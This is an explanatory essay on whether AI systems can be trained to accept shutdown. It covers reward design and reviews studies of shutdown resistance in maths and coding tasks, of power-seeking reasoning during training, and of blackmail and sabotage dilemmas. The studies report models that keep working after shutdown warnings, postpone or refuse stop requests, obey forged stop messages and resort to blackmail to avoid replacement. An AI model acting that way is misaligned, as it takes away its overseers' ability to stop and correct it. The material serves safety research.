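Designers of language-model training often don't really choose a discount factor (γ). Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM*, a paper introducing a set of training environments, that the role of γ depends on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, an episode runs to thousands of steps, and successful projects have tended to set γ to 1 and reward only the final result. If each complete response is a step, answering a question takes one step, so there is no later reward for γ to reduce. For tasks with several turns, such as games or web searches, many researchers treat the whole interaction as a single step, which again fixes γ at 1.

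They do this in order to use GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts the same task several times. The method reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If R is the total reward for one attempt, the strength of the reinforcement is

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The total R is an undiscounted sum. To estimate each turn's value separately, the trainer would have to sample several continuations from every turn. With eight continuations per turn, a five-turn conversation would branch into 8⁵ = 32,768 versions.

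The formula has an odd consequence for compliance rewards. Suppose a shutdown request arrives in every attempt, finishing the task earns 1, and stopping earns b. If a share q of the group stops and the rest finish, the reinforcement for stopping is

$$A_{\text{stop}} = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

with a plus sign if b is above 1 and a minus sign if it is below. When two attempts in eight stop, the result is 1.73 whether b is 1.01 or 100, because a larger payment raises the top and bottom of the fraction in the same proportion. The break-even point still decides which behaviour the training favours, but paying ten times as much buys no extra reinforcement. If no attempt in the group stops, the compliance reward has no effect at all. Hudson's gridworld agents, which rarely collected their large bonus, may have had a similar problem.

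The break-even compliance reward is also small in this kind of training. A model that earns 1 for a successful result and succeeds with probability P gives up an expected reward of P by stopping, so the compliance reward never has to exceed 1, however many turns remain. But for a coffee robot with an endless job, no compliance reward is large enough at γ = 1.

A different training method lets γ shape what a language model learns. Liu and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, to train a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model received feedback on whether the number was larger or smaller. Lower values of γ led it to finish in fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 (log₂ 50) needed when each guess halves the range. Researchers who use GRPO have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to make their agents more efficient.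 The guessing game had no off switch, and training a model to finish an episode quickly doesn't necessarily reduce the weight it gives to what happens afterward.

### Too narrow or too weak

Thornley doubts that developers could rely on a trained aversion to tampering with a shutdown button. He imagines an agent that receives less reward whenever it blocks a person's access to the button. After enough episodes, the agent stops blocking access, but it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training. It might still talk the person out of pressing the button, or get another system to block access.

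The developers could train against those too, but they still couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or a long list of specific aversions. Thornley thinks the concept of tampering is complicated enough that the list is a real possibility. His theorem about patience makes this more worrying, because a patient agent may give up a lot to find a method that isn't on the list.

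An aversion could also be general but too weak. It might outweigh anything the agent could gain in training, but not a much larger opportunity the agent finds once deployed.

Narrowness and weakness in a trained disposition to comply should show up in different experiments. If the disposition is narrow, compliance will change with the wording, tools or setting even when little is at stake, while if it is weak, compliance will fall as the stakes for the model rise. Researchers have so far learned much more about narrowness because they have varied prompts and tasks far more often than stakes.

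### Unfinished maths problems

The research organisation Palisade ran some of the best-known shutdown experiments. As Thorstad describes them, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models maths problems that each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model saw a warning that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of cases.

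An explicit instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2 per cent of the time when told that the shutdown instruction had priority over any other.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report a similar experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. After the warning, the model was supposed to request the next problem immediately, which would trigger the shutdown. The team counted any other response as a failure, including harmless attempts to hand in answers early, so its rates are not comparable with Palisade's. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes in each condition.

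| Condition | Share of episodes in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

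OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 samples. Even 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the original resistance to unclear instructions, with Gemini treating the maths problems as its main job. In a third of the episodes where it failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. That share was 89 per cent among failures that followed an advance instruction. In the post's comments, one of the investigators compared the model to someone in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game.

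Palisade's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the result matters. Thorstad objects that it comes from a single kind of task in which no serious harm was possible, and that most of the resistance after clearer instructions came from one model in thirteen. A commenter on the DeepMind post replied that an unfinished task is exactly what would, in theory, make a model resist shutdown. The commenter argued that developers can write an instruction against each form of resistance they foresee, but these instructions won't cover the forms they don't foresee. Another participant thought the problem would be much more manageable if models reliably follow written priorities.

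The experiments fit the break-even account in one respect. Once the model had submitted its answers, it had nothing left to gain from continuing to run, and it complied without a compliance reward. But clearer instructions raised compliance from 7 to 100 per cent while the task remained unfinished. An ideal reward maximiser would change its behaviour only if the new wording changed the rewards it expected. It seems more likely that the models were determining which instruction took priority.

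Threatening the models with replacement was a small test of how strong their compliance was. They still complied, though they may not have treated the threat as real. There is better evidence that compliance is narrow, because Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in the DeepMind team's environment than the team's own prompts did, although both told the model to allow shutdown.

### Stop requests during software work

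In the maths experiments, models had to guess whether a stop message was genuine. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), models can check a cryptographic signature that shows whether a shutdown request comes from the trusted operator. The method cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or check the signature first.

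The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and coding agents). Biyani and colleagues took 50 recordings from each source and planned 63,000 tests, covering seven models and six kinds of request at ten points in each recording. The requests included a plain order to stop, news of a production failure and a warning that the budget was nearly exhausted.

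A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to keep working. In the main tests, 0.8 per cent of responses were non-compliant on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The first four columns of figures below give non-compliance in per cent. The last shows how many of 32 fake requests hidden in files or query results got the model to stop when it had no signature to check.

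| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12 |
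| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

A model with a low non-compliance rate can still often fail to register a decision to stop. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen registered one in only 73.9 per cent of responses and DeepSeek in 71.5 per cent. Many of their remaining replies contained neither a valid decision nor any further work. Biyani and colleagues counted these separately, but they also matter to an overseer who needs an agent to stop.

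The figures make some other replies look worse than they were. On SWE-chat, 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant replies with a usable label accepted the shutdown in words but chose "postpone". The share across all models was 46 per cent for the plain order to stop, which Qwen failed to follow 18.2 per cent of the time. The models that gave these replies may have misunderstood the controls.

The signature check didn't remove all resistance. About 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, compared with 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In 12 to 26 per cent of non-compliant replies, depending on the dataset, the stated reason was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, more than half gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons may not be the real ones.

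Doubts about whether a request is authorised seem to affect compliance a great deal. When Fable 5 could check the signature on Terminal-Bench, it never postponed, refused or tried to go on working, although about 6 per cent of its replies contained no valid decision. When it couldn't check, it failed to comply in 23 per cent of cases. The two sets of tests also differed in other ways, such as the number of points at which requests arrived. Gemini complied more often with unsigned requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Rewarding a model for stopping at every shutdown message would encourage this mistake. To produce an agent that obeys only its authorised overseer, the reward would have to depend on where the request came from.

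These tests measure only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The researchers also blocked the models' commands, so the tests recorded attempts to continue but no actual escapes from shutdown. The models may also have recognised the benchmark recordings as tests. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use.

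### Progress through the task

The ten interruption points come closest to testing the effect of horizon. Theory predicts opposite trends across them, depending on how the reward arrives. A coffee robot that earns a reward of 1 per cup has less to lose as its shift nears the end, so it should become more likely to comply. If a model instead earns its whole reward for a finished result, it has more to lose as success becomes more likely, so it should become less likely to comply. Both should comply readily once the work is complete.

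The table shows how non-compliance, in per cent, varied with the position of the request in the recording.

| Responses | First tenth | Sixth tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all models | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, all models | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, all models, without replies that called the request suspicious | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
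| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | 1.0 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, Qwen | 21.6 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

On SWE-bench, resistance roughly quadrupled during the task, though unevenly and from a very low level. In the first three tenths, no model justified continuing by saying it was nearly finished, but a few did later. This resembles the pattern for a reward that comes at the end. On SWE-chat, the rate of resistance stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent throughout.

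The Terminal-Bench results are harder to interpret. Qwen often dismissed early requests as suspicious and did so less as the recording went on, which hides any effect of progress in the overall figures. Excluding the replies that called the request suspicious, resistance rises towards the middle of the recording and then falls. The fall would make sense if many tasks were already complete by then, but Biyani and colleagues measured position by the number of messages rather than the work done.

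Of the six requests, the one saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes had the lowest non-compliance in all three datasets, at 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 per cent. This may be because a model that cares about finishing useful work has little reason to continue once the work is unwanted. But the six messages differed in several ways at once, and on SWE-bench the rate for this one was only 0.1 percentage points below the rate for the plain order to stop.

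We can't determine from these comparisons how large a compliance reward would have to be. The researchers offered no reward, every task fitted into a single session, and nobody knows what discount factor, if any, describes the models' choices. A rise in resistance near the end of a coding job may reflect a preference for finishing tasks, which a model could have without any interest in the distant future.

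### Reward for other things

Models that have learned to comply usually go through further training on tasks unrelated to shutdown. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through this process. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) rewards a model for answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics or coding.

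At 16 stages of training, the researchers gave the model the same 76 prompts and asked GPT-4o whether each response contained the kind of reasoning that theory predicts in power-seeking agents. Evading shutdown was one of six categories, which also included deception, hacking and self-copying. The study reports a combined rate and doesn't establish how often the model would resist a real shutdown request.

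| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The final decline is probably real for these prompts. Between the first stage and the last, 13 responses lost the reasoning in question and 3 gained it. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

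The peak is less certain because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses at step 200, compared with 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which could have affected the rates if reinforcement learning changed how long the model reasoned before answering.

If the pattern holds for shutdown, a developer who tested the model at step 200 would draw the opposite conclusion from one who tested it at the end, even though nobody added a compliance reward or a penalty for resistance in between. The result is also evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. But the rewards were for short, self-contained problems, so the result provides little evidence about training on jobs that last for weeks.

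### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic has tested Thornley's worry about narrowness more directly, though with other kinds of misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model may use blackmail to avoid being switched off, but the tests measure whether it chooses the misconduct, not whether it stops when an authorised person asks.

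Models can also behave this way without an unfinished task. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed to Anthropic's original 2025 study of these dilemmas, in which most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement had the same priorities.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause in Claude 4 was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. The model had learned to behave well in conversation, but this didn't carry over reliably when it acted on its own with access to email.

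The researchers then compared several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over the three kinds of dilemma.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples of good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and careful ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
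| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the last kind of training, the model never faced a temptation itself. A user might ask how to reach a reasonable goal that would require breaking a rule, and the model would give a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit those principles, the rate of misconduct rose to 19 per cent.

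Training on cases like the test reduced misconduct on that test but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases similar to the test, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

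The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. They don't claim it would last through training that rewards cheating.

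Rewarding a model for stopping trains it on particular cases. Most of Anthropic's comparisons used example answers, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. By analogy, a developer who rewards a model for accepting shutdown in a thousand coding tasks might get excellent results on the next thousand but learn little about what the model would do elsewhere. Explaining to the model why an overseer should be able to stop it might generalize better. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on shutdown requests.

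Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests of misconduct, but Kutasov and colleagues concede that their audits can't rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own. They also don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

Unrelated training can also change a disposition unintentionally. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small sets of ordinary-looking examples that cause unwanted behaviour in other areas. The sets covered eight kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data could pick out a behaviour it caused in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

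Because Ye and colleagues were looking for harmful data, their count doesn't show how often developers come across it by accident. It has happened at least once, with a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. A developer who adds new training data to a model that accepts shutdown therefore can't tell from reading the data whether the model will still accept shutdown, and has to test it again.
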